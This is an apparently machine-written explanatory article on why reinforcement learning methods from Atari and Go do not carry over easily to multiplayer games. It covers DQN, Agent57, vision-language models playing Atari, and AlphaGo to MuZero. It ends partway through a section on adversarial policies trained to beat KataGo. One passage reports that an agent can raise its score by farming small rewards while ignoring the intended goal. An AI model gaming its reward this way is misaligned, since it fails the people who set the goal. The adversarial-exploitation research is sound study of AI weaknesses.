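# General game-playing AI and modern multiplayer games: why the methods that worked for Atari and Go do not simply carry over

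## What a game looks like to a learning program

A general game-playing program can play many different games, including, in the most ambitious version, games that nobody prepared it for. Most game programs are specialised. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. In the 2010s researchers found a less specialised approach in deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to act by trial, error and reward. Programs trained this way learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen and reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against themselves. Modern multiplayer games put many human players into one match and hide much of the situation from each of them. The methods that worked for Atari and Go do not simply carry over to these games, in large part because the earlier problems were small or had been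 simplified by their designers.

Defining "small" here requires a formal description of a game, which a toy example can illustrate. Michael Littman's 1994 paper *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses a soccer match on a grid of four rows and five columns. Two players, A and B, stand on different squares. On each turn, both choose one of five actions: move north, south, east or west, or stand still. The game then carries out the two moves in random order. A player who takes the ball into the correct goal scores a point, and the board resets. A player who tries to enter an occupied square stays put, and the ball goes to the player already there.

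### States, actions and rewards

The state of this game is everything needed to continue it: where A stands, where B stands, and who has the ball. Twenty squares for A, nineteen for B and two possible ball carriers make 760 states. The action space is the set of five moves. A transition is the step from one state to the next. Because the order of moves is random, the rules fix only a probability for each possible next state. The reward is a number received after each transition, here 1 when A scores, −1 when B scores and 0 otherwise.

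Suppose for now that B moves at random and never learns. A then faces a Markov decision process, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) defines by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how play got there. Grid soccer meets this condition, and chess almost does, but Plaat points out that the rules against repeating positions require a memory of earlier ones.

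The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A learning program tries to maximise the discounted return, which *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where R is the reward at each later step. Littman set γ to 0.9. A goal on the very next step then counts 1, and a goal on the tenth step about 0.39. One can also read γ as the chance that the match goes on after each move, which at 0.9 gives a match of ten moves on average.

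A policy is a rule that turns what the program receives into an action, or into a probability for each action. A value function estimates how well a player will do from a given state. For a fixed policy π, the Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V_{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r + \gamma V_{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over all possible outcomes while the player follows π. In words, a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, weighted by probability. If B is out of the way and only the next goal counts, holding the ball one step from the goal is worth 1, two steps away 0.9, and three steps away 0.81. A program that knows these values can find its way to the goal by moving to positions with higher values.

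Q-learning, the method Littman started from, finds such numbers by practice. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and after each move it shifts one entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the best value now listed for the next state. For grid soccer, the table has 3,800 entries. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) started from screens of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, which allow too many possible pictures to list in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The network has far fewer adjustable numbers than the game has states, so what it learns from one screen also affects its output for similar ones.

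In tree search, a program looks ahead by using a model of the game to try out sequences of moves and compare where they lead. Three turns of grid soccer already contain 15,625 combinations of the two players' moves. In self-play, a program trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves along with it.

### Hidden state and other players

If the ball is hidden, A still sees where both players stand but not who has possession, so the 760 states produce only 380 different observations, and each observation fits two states that call for opposite behaviour. The game is now a partially observable Markov decision process, which has the same five ingredients plus a function that maps each state to an observation. The policy has to work from the observation alone. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which calls the assumption of a fully visible state "somewhat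 unrealistic", describes two remedies. A program can keep a belief, which is an estimate of the state that it updates after every action and observation. In hidden-ball soccer the belief would be a single number, the probability that A has the ball. More commonly, deep-learning programs use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next.

When B learns as well, the game can be modeled as a Markov game, in which each player has its own action space and reward function, and the next state depends on all the players' simultaneous actions. Grid soccer is zero-sum, since whatever A gains B loses, so it needs only one reward function, which A tries to maximize and B tries to minimize. Littman conceded that this special case makes the mathematics easier and leaves out cooperation.

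A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that needs no randomness. In a Markov game, which policy is best depends on the opponent. Littman used the minimax standard, judging each policy by how it does against its worst-case opponent. By that standard, a good attacker in grid soccer must be partly unpredictable, as in rock, paper, scissors, because a clever defender can block any predictable attacker forever.

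### Four ways to make the problem smaller

Few games are as small as grid soccer, and for most of them someone has to do some cutting. The formal description shows where.

Designers can compress what the program observes. If A observes only B's position relative to its own and who has the ball, the 760 states shrink to 124 observations, but these no longer show how far away the goal is. Mnih and colleagues similarly compressed the Atari screen by turning it grey and shrinking it before the network received it.

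They can also limit what the program may do. Without "stand still", each player has four moves, and a turn has sixteen combinations instead of twenty-five. But Littman gives a position in which B blocks the way and A can be sure of an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and going south. If either move is removed, A can no longer guarantee an opening.

A learning program can also reduce its work by considering less of the future. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names the usual methods, which are a fixed number of steps per episode (the horizon) or a discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a goal on the fiftieth step is worth less than a hundredth of an immediate one, so a plan that needs fifty steps of preparation has little effect on the program's choices. Littman notes that some Markov games have no optimal strategy without discounting,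 because a player always does better by putting off the risky move a little longer. Tree search instead examines a limited number of moves and uses a value function to estimate the rest of the game.

Finally, designers can keep the rest of the environment fixed, especially the other players. If B follows a fixed policy, B becomes part of the environment, and the Markov game becomes a one-player problem that ordinary Q-learning can solve. Littman measured the drawback of this approach by training a Q-learning program against an opponent that moved at random. The program won 99.4% of its games against that opponent but 26% against a simple hand-written player. When he froze the program and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, the program won none of roughly 5,500 games.

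Training against a learning partner did not by itself solve the problem. A Q-learning program trained against another Q-learner also failed to win a single game against its own challenger. A program that used minimax in place of plain maximisation, and also trained against a learner of its own type, won 37.5% of its games, far better than none but short of the 50% that a perfect player would reach. Littman attributes the Q-learner's failure to its search for policies without randomness, because every such attack on this grid has a perfect defence. The game and algorithm are simple, so the percentages mean little for larger systems, but the same weakness applies generally to programs that treat their opponents as a fixed part of the environment, which have no protection when those opponents adapt.

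In all these cases a person decides what to leave out before learning begins. Neural networks can also learn compact descriptions during training, a process that fits Plaat's account of generalisation as moving from a high-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one. A network that learned grid soccer from pictures might come to respond to the distance between the players and ignore the colour of the grass without being told to. The Atari program combined the two approaches. Mnih and colleagues specified how to shrink the screen image, and the network learned its own features from the result.

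An imposed reduction changes the game, and training cannot recover what it removes. Part of the credit for a win therefore belongs to the designer who knew what was safe to remove. A learned reduction leaves the game intact, and further training can revise it if the network has discarded something useful. However, it is fitted to the situations that came up in training and may not suit others. Littman's Q-learner used a table rather than a network, but it illustrates the danger, since practice against random moves did little to prepare it for a competent defender.

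### Three meanings of "general"

Researchers have used "general" for at least three different achievements, and arguments about game-playing AI often slide from one to another.

Some general game-playing systems carry over the algorithm and its settings from one game to the next, but researchers train a new player for each game. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven Atari games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero and trained a separate copy for each game, which took about nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi (Japanese chess) and thirteen days for Go. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), classes both systems as per-game training.

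An older tradition, General Game Playing, asks for a program that receives the rules of a new game and plays it at once. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Pitrat in 1968. It became an organised field with the International General Game Playing Competition, which ran every year from 2005 to 2016. At the start of a match, a game manager program sent each contestant its role and the rules, written in a logical notation called Game Description Language. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than fifty lines in this notation and chess several hundred. Contestants had five or ten minutes to study the game and then one minute per move, according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Many of the games were variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylinder.

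Early contestants relied on rules of thumb that were supposed to work in any game, such as leaving the opponent few moves. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes how this failed in the 2006 final. Cluneplayer, the previous year's winner, had used its study time to weight these rules and had settled on restricting its opponent. The game was a checkers variant with forced moves, and the best way the program found to restrict its opponent was to sacrifice its own pieces. From 2007, CadiaPlayer won three titles with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that turned out well. *Recent Advances in General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Park and colleagues, 2015) explains that this method can work without any prior criteria for a good position, because it only has to simulate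 the game and read off the result.

That requirement is easy to meet when the rules are written in a form a computer can run. The original notation gave contestants the complete state, the legal moves and an exact simulator, and it excluded chance and hidden information. Preliminary rounds included games for more than two players, but the finals were always one against one. A later extension added dice and hidden cards. Miernik and colleagues report that the descriptions became long and the logical reasoning became slow, and that the slowness was one reason the approach lost popularity. Newer rule languages are much faster. Playing strength was a separate problem, and in 2018 Silver and colleagues still called general game-playing systems "comparatively weak".

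Besides running the rules, a program can examine them for a way to make the game smaller. If a game consists of several independent games side by side, a naive search multiplies their possible moves together, while a program that detects the split can solve each part separately. Algorithms for this existed by 2013, but Genesereth and Björnsson knew of no contestant that had used them effectively in competition.

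In the most demanding sense of general game playing, one trained agent faces an unknown game without being given the rules and has to discover through play what the controls do and what counts as success. Genesereth and Björnsson described something close to this as "really general game playing", in which a program has sensors, ways to act and a meter that shows how well it is doing, and knows nothing else about the world. They thought it "not likely to be worked on soon". Researchers now pursue it with general agents that start from pretrained models, which are networks that have already learned from large amounts of text, images or video. Luo and colleagues caution that playing many games with one set of weights does not yet prove that an agent can do this, because playing a game outside the training set is an additional test.

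The Atari and Go systems used general algorithms, but they had to be trained separately for each game. AlphaZero had the rules, like a competitor in General Game Playing, but it needed hours or days of training, while the competitor had only minutes. The Atari program didn't have the rules and learned each game by playing it for millions of frames.

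## How Atari games were reduced to a manageable problem

Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind called their Atari program the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. It played games using the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The package sends a learning program the screen image and the change in score, and the program sends back a joystick action. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains why these games suit research on general ability. They differ a good deal from one another, people find them challenging, and the companies that wrote them had no reason to favor any particular research method.

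DQN received only the picture, the score, a signal that the game had ended, and the set of possible actions. Processing the raw picture took a lot of computation, and most of the simplifying started with the picture.

### From the screen to the network

The console draws 60 pictures a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Each picture has separate values for red, green and blue, so it consists of 100,800 numbers. Turning it grey leaves 33,600. DQN's preprocessing then shrank the picture to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area, which left 7,056. Mnih and colleagues used a square because the software that ran their network on graphics chips accepted only square images.

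A single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The program therefore fed the network the last four pictures together, as a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Although this made the input larger, it simplified the problem because the network could work out the direction of motion. Four full-colour screens contain 403,200 numbers, so the network received 7% of the raw data.

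DQN processed only every fourth frame and repeated its last action in between, so it made fifteen decisions a second instead of sixty. Mnih and colleagues did this because running the game takes far less computation than running the network, so the program could play about four times as many games in the same time. Repeating actions also leaves fewer steps between a move and its result. A point scored ten seconds after the move that earned it is 600 steps away at the full rate and 150 steps away with repetition. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the point counts for 0.2% of its value in the first case and 22% in the second.

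The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and using only every fourth frame made them invisible. Mnih and colleagues therefore used every third frame for that game, the only setting they changed between games. The later version of DQN merged two successive frames into one. Machado and colleagues explain that this imitates 1970s televisions, whose screens faded slowly enough to hide the blinking from human players.

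The action space needed little reduction because the joystick allows only eighteen actions. The stick has nine positions, counting the centre, and the button can be pressed or not in each. Some games use as few as four actions. The network has one output for each action, so a single pass through it gives the values of all of them.

Scores were harder to standardize because some games award points in ones and others in hundreds. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain with 1 and every loss with −1. This let them use the same learning rate for every game, but the program then received the same reward for hitting a target worth 200 points as for one worth 10.

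### What the network learned for itself

The network's first layer applies 16 filters, which are small grids of weights that respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the picture. A second layer applies 32 filters to the results. A third layer reduces the second layer's output to 256 numbers, and the last layer uses them to calculate the action values. The dimensions in the 2013 paper imply about 680,000 adjustable weights, nearly all of them in the third layer.

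People decided how to reduce the input from 403,200 numbers to 28,224 and set the size of the summary at 256 numbers, but training determined what those 256 numbers represented. Earlier Atari programs had used hand-designed features. Some, for instance, treated each of the console's colours as a separate layer, which nearly amounts to labelling the objects. DQN had to learn to detect objects from the picture.

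The design of a network contains assumptions about what matters in a picture. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) designed simple features by hand that copied the assumptions in DQN's network. A linear method using these features, without a deep network, achieved scores competitive with DQN's. Some of the performance that seemed to depend on learned vision could therefore be achieved by building in the right assumptions.

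### The update rule

DQN starts by acting at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions falls to 10%. Otherwise, the program takes the action with the highest estimated value. It stores each step in a replay memory as the input s, the action a, the reward r and the next input s′. The memory holds the most recent million frames.

After each action, the program draws 32 stored steps at random. For each one it calculates a target:

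$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

If the game ended at that step, the target is just r. The program then changes the network's weights, θ, a little in the direction that reduces the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \left( y - Q(s, a; \theta) \right)^2$$

θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, used so that the target does not change with every update. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 0.50, the move earns no immediate reward, and the best action in the next position has an estimated value of 0.80. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.792, so the update raises the estimate for moving left. Over many updates, the value of a point spreads back to the moves that led to it.

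DQN uses the Q-learning rule from grid soccer, with a network in place of the table. Earlier attempts at that combination had often been unstable, and DQN's main remedy was the replay memory. Successive pictures are nearly identical, so training on them in order gives the network little variety. The network's current choices also determine its next training data, so a program that favours moving left soon gets data only from the left side of the screen. Drawing at random from a long memory averages over many past situations and uses each one several times. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched the replay memory off.

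### What the games supplied

The games themselves had properties that made learning easier. DQN was the only player, since even the opponent in Pong is part of the game's program and never learns. The score provided a running measure of success, so nobody had to define one. However, Machado and colleagues warn that a program can sometimes raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the goal.

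Almost everything relevant was on the screen. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and Machado and colleagues note that the contents of that memory and the joystick input are enough to work out the next state. The Arcade Learning Environment was also fully deterministic. Each game always began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result.

Losing a game did not hold up training, because the emulator could restart it immediately, as often as necessary. The usual training run grew to 200 million frames, which would take about 38 days at the console's normal speed. In the later version of DQN, training episodes also ended whenever the player lost a life. Machado and colleagues advise against this because it gives the program information about the game that a general learner should not need.

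Looking back at DeepMind's early games research, Moufarek and Bolton write in *From Atari to EVE Online* (2026) that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". Most Atari games provided both.

### Results on 49 games

The 2013 version beat earlier learning methods on six of its seven games and an expert human on three. In 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in the journal Nature, with the same network design and settings throughout but a separately trained network for each game. To compare games with different scoring, the researchers used a percentage on which random play counts as 0 and a professional games tester as 100:

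$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

DQN's 2013 scores on this measure varied widely between games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, DQN averaged 168 points, the human 31 and random play 1.2, which gives DQN a score of 560%. In the submarine game Seaquest, DQN averaged 1,705 points and the human 28,010, which gives DQN less than 6%.

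Kumaran and Hassabis report that, across the full set of games, DQN outperformed earlier methods on 43 and exceeded 75% of the human level on more than half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it and destroyed the bricks from there. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Why sparse rewards defeated DQN

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground maze. The first points come from a key, and reaching it means climbing ladders and getting past a rolling skull without falling. DQN could find the key only through its random actions. If only one sequence of 20 actions led to the key, with 18 choices at each step, there would be about 10²⁵ sequences to try. Many different routes would work, so the real odds are better, but *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) notes that games of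 this kind may require hundreds of actions before the first reward.

Until the program receives a nonzero reward r, the update rule cannot help it learn which actions are better, because each target is only a discounted copy of the network's own estimate for the next picture.

One workaround used the emulator's ability to restart a game from any saved point. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) began training from positions that human players had reached. Results improved substantially on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a similarly difficult game. But the human players had done the exploring, and the method depends on a game that can be saved and reloaded at will.

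In Skiing, the player has to pass through gates down a slope, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on that time, so the program has to work out which of many earlier moves made the result worse.

### How Agent57 passed the human baseline

Agent57, another DeepMind system, was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. Badia and colleagues dealt with exploration by adding a reward for novelty to the game's own reward:

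$$r = r^{\text{game}} + \beta \, r^{\text{novelty}}$$

The novelty reward has two parts. The first compares the current observation with a memory of the current game and decreases quickly as the program revisits the same places. The second decreases slowly throughout training. Together they reward the program for entering the next room even when the score stays at zero.

Games differ in how much novelty is worth pursuing and how far ahead the program needs to look. Agent57 therefore learned 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor, the latter between 0.99 and 0.9999. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 decisions, and 0.9999 gives roughly 10,000. At the start of each game, a controller picked one of the 32 policies, favouring those that had recently scored well while still trying the others. In several games, it chose exploratory policies with short horizons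 early in training and moved to longer horizons later.

Badia and colleagues tested whether one discount factor could work for every game. Fixing it at 0.9999 let an older agent, R2D2, pass the human baseline on Skiing but made the agent unstable across the rest of the games.

Agent57 surpassed the human scores on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion on Skiing, equal to about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented a successor called MEME, which sharply reduced the amount of play needed. After 200 million frames, MEME averaged about 862,000 points on Asterix, more than Agent57 had reached after 90 billion. On Alien, however, MEME was still at about 41,000 points, against 253,000 for the longer-trained Agent57.

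An average over all games would have hidden what Agent57 achieved. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of the game, had a higher average than Agent57, helped by a score of more than 27,000% on Beam Rider. But it did no better than random play on Venture and beat the human baseline on only 51 games. Badia and colleagues therefore also reported an average that caps each game's score at 100%. On that measure, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero about 90%.

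Scores can exceed the human baseline, which Badia and colleagues acknowledge may understate what people can do. They also counted Agent57's best result during training as its final score, which, as Machado and colleagues had pointed out, makes a program look somewhat better than it is. Agent57 used the same algorithm for all 57 games but was trained separately on each one.

### How much had the programs learned?

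A high score on a deterministic game does not show that a program can react to what it sees. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that records every sequence of actions and observations it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally making a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

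Sticky actions were introduced to expose this kind of memorisation. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong, but a player who watches the screen can adjust. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
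|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. This is good evidence that DQN had learned to respond to the screen, at least in these five games. But DQN trained and played under the same conditions each time, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would play if the game itself changed.

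Kansky, Silver and colleagues tried this with Breakout in *Schema Networks* (2017), using A3C rather than DQN. A3C is a later deep reinforcement learning method that learns from several copies of a game at once. The researchers trained it on the standard game, then changed the layout and allowed no further learning. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points. With a wall in the middle of the screen, it averaged 9.6. In a version with three balls and no bricks, where a perfect player would never lose a point, it averaged −39.

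Kansky and colleagues' own system did much better, scoring 41 points with the raised paddle and having almost no losses with three balls. It learned rules of cause and effect between objects and used them to plan, so it did not need a new policy for a new layout. It was also given a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. When the researchers gave A3C similar information, its average with the raised paddle rose to 11.

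The experiment is a limited test of deep reinforcement learning. A3C trained for only 200,000 frames, a fiftieth of DQN's training in 2013. Kansky and colleagues also do not report its score on the standard game, so readers cannot tell how much the changes lowered its performance. Still, a person who can play Breakout would hardly notice a slightly higher paddle. A policy trained on one layout can score well without learning to separate the paddle from its usual position.

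### Vision-language models on Atari

Atari has since returned as a test for vision-language models, pretrained models that take in both pictures and text. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 games. The models had no training for the test. They received written instructions for each game and played it for 30 seconds of game time, and the game paused while they chose their next one to ten actions.

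Most of the language models did better than random play, but they usually lost to networks trained by reinforcement learning on a single game. Such networks were available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first on 14. The comparison is uneven in both directions, since the specialised networks were trained at length on one game, while the language models were given an explanation of the rules and had no time limit.

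The models had the most trouble with motion. On multiple-choice questions about game pictures, they identified objects and their positions with 61% to 100% accuracy, but identified how something was moving with only 47% to 74% accuracy. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a ball heading down and to the left as heading down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times. More reasoning did not reliably help, because the models often reasoned carefully from a wrong description of the screen.

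What the model observes also still matters. Fu and colleagues normally showed the model only the current picture, the last three turns and up to three earlier turns that had brought a reward. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the whole history of a Breakout game, it did nothing on almost half of its turns later in the run, compared with fewer than 1% under the shorter format.

These results do not cover the newest models. Fu and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to classify the other models' mistakes, but did not have it play the games. It answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best model they tested as a player.

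## How Go was reduced to a manageable problem

Go starts with an empty board of 19 × 19 = 361 points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Atari observations had to be shrunk a lot, but a Go observation is already small because each point is either empty, black or white. Go is difficult because a game can continue in so many ways.

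A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. The game tree therefore contains roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. Chess, with about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns per game, has about 10¹²³. Many sequences lead to the same position, so there are fewer positions than sequences, but still too many to check. The board has 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², possible arrangements, and about 1% of them are legal. A computer that had checked a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

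From the 1950s, chess programs relied on minimax search, which looks as far ahead as it can and tries every move, in case one that looks harmless leads to an attack. This worked poorly in Go. Plaat describes how Monte Carlo tree search broke with this approach in 2006 by deliberately skipping many moves. Go programs became much stronger but then stayed at the level of a good amateur for years.

### Cutting the breadth and depth of the search

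DeepMind's AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, which guides where the search looks first. It learned from human experts' moves and then from self-play. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop after a few moves instead of playing every line to the end. AlphaGo combined this estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

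Suppose the policy network leaves five moves worth considering at each turn, and the value network lets the search stop after ten moves by judging the position reached. The policy network alone would reduce the search to 5¹⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵, sequences, and the value network alone would reduce it to 250¹⁰, or about 10²⁴. Together they would reduce it to 5¹⁰, or just under ten million.

The actual search has no fixed limit of five moves or ten turns. It builds its tree one position at a time, through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new position. The networks evaluate that position, and the program uses the result to update every move on the path. On the way down, it picks the move a with the highest total in this formula:

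$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

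Here is an invented position after 25 simulations, with c set to 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 18 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.06 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The program tries B next. Suppose the simulation finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns −0.55. B's average falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and its total to 0.24, so the next simulation goes to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most simulations, which is safer than playing one with a high average from only a few.

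The remaining moves share the last 4% of probability. A move with a probability of 0.001 and a starting Q of 0 has a total of 0.005. If A's average stays at 0.10, the search will not try that move until it has run more than ten thousand simulations. In practice the policy network has removed the move, although nobody decided in advance that the program should ignore it. The search can partly correct this learned reduction, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing.

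AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Plaat notes that experts had thought even grandmaster level was at least another ten years away.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo still depended on records of human games and hand-designed board features. Google DeepMind (2017) announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used neither. It began training with random play, took the stones on the board as input, and used a single network to produce both the move probabilities and the value estimate.

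Without human games to copy, AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. In the example above, the network gave move B a probability of 30%. If the full search ends up spending 65% of its simulations on B, the search has improved on the network's first guess, and 65% becomes the new training target. After the game, the network also learns from the result. For each position, training reduces the error

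$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where z is the final result (1 or −1), v is the network's value estimate, π is the share of simulations each move received, and p is the network's probability for it. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets. But AlphaGo Zero was still a Go program. It knew the rules exactly, and its training used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value.

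AlphaZero, which also played chess and shogi, dropped the assumption that the board is symmetric, because chess pawns move in only one direction. Its search still needed a perfect copy of the rules, and people still decided how to encode each game's board and moves.

MuZero, the next program in the series, did without the rules in its search. As Moufarek and Bolton put it, it learned to play "without even knowing the rules". It has three learned functions:

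$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function h turns the observation o into a list of numbers, s⁰. The function g takes this list and a possible move and predicts the reward and the next list. The function f gives move probabilities and a value for each list, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. MuZero searches through these lists without reconstructing the board. The lists only have to contain what helps predict rewards, values and good moves, so MuZero learned a compact description of both the game and the current position.

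MuZero's search did not need written rules, so DeepMind could use the same approach on Atari, where it had none to search with. In Go, MuZero's training still depended on a program that implemented the rules. That program ran the games, identified the legal moves in the current position, and determined the winner.

### What the rules of Go make easy

Both players see the whole board, so the program does not have to estimate a hidden state. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so programs also keep a record of past moves, which the current board does not show.

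A Go program can simulate a move almost instantly by adding a stone to a copy of the board, and the result is exactly what would happen in the real game. The real position doesn't change during the search, so the program can try thousands of continuations before making its move.

The players also take turns. If both chose a move at once, each turn would have about 62,500 combinations instead of 250 moves. Because the board is fully visible and the opponent sees each move before replying, a perfect player has no reason to hide its intentions and does not need the randomness that grid soccer required.

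The board never changes size, so the network can have 362 outputs, one for each point and one for passing. Every game also has a clear winner. White receives compensation points, called komi, for moving second, and including a half point, as in 7.5, rules out a draw. The reward is therefore a single undisputed number, but it arrives only once, after about 150 moves. DQN would have struggled with such a late reward. Self-play makes it usable because even a game between two beginners provides an example of winning.

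### Why every position has one value

The last thing Go supplies is a pair of players with exactly opposed interests. Call the result 1 if Black wins and −1 if White wins. Black wants the highest number and White the lowest, which gives a rule for the value of any position s:

$$v^*(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a v^*(s'_a) & \text{if Black is to move} \\ \min_a v^*(s'_a) & \text{if White is to move} \end{cases}$$

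Here s′ₐ is the position after move a. Suppose Black has two moves near the end of a game. After the first, White has one reply that wins and one that loses. White will choose the winning reply, so Black's first move is worth −1. The second move is worth 1 because every reply by White loses. Black will play the second move, so the position is worth 1. Working backwards from finished games like this gives every position exactly one value.

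The same holds for two-player zero-sum games in general, including those in which players must randomize. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Suppose a game had two equilibria, one in which Black wins 50% of the time and another in which Black wins 60%. If Black plays the strategy from the second against White's strategy from the first, Black can win at most 50%, because otherwise Black would have gained by switching in the first equilibrium. But Black must also win at least 60%, because otherwise White would have gained by switching in the second. This is a contradiction, so all equilibria have the same value. The argument fails with three or more players.

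For self-play, this means that the correct value of a position does not depend on the opponent. The opponent changes throughout training, but the value the network should eventually learn stays the same.

Nobody knows the true value of the empty 19 × 19 board. Exact answers exist for smaller questions, such as whether a group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 such problems that search programs have solved. These programs save work by identifying the part of the board that matters, and they produce a proof. A value network produces only an estimate, based on games between versions of the same program. If both versions share a blind spot, neither exploits it, so the results don't reveal it.

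### How weak players beat KataGo

Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. It is how much better the best possible opponent does against a strategy than it would against perfect play. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, and idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium. Calculating the exploitability of a full-size Go program is impossible, but if any opponent reliably beats the program, the program's exploitability must be high.

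In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses AlphaZero's training method but adds back some human knowledge of Go. For example, one of its inputs marks ladders, zigzag chases that beginners learn early and that ELF OpenGo, another AlphaZero-style program, often mishandled. KataGo's changes to the method made its training far more efficient than ELF OpenGo's.

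Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained only an adversary to play against it, as Littman had done with his grid-soccer programs. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's network to predict its replies, so the adversary learned which moves would lead this particular program into mistakes. The researchers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.

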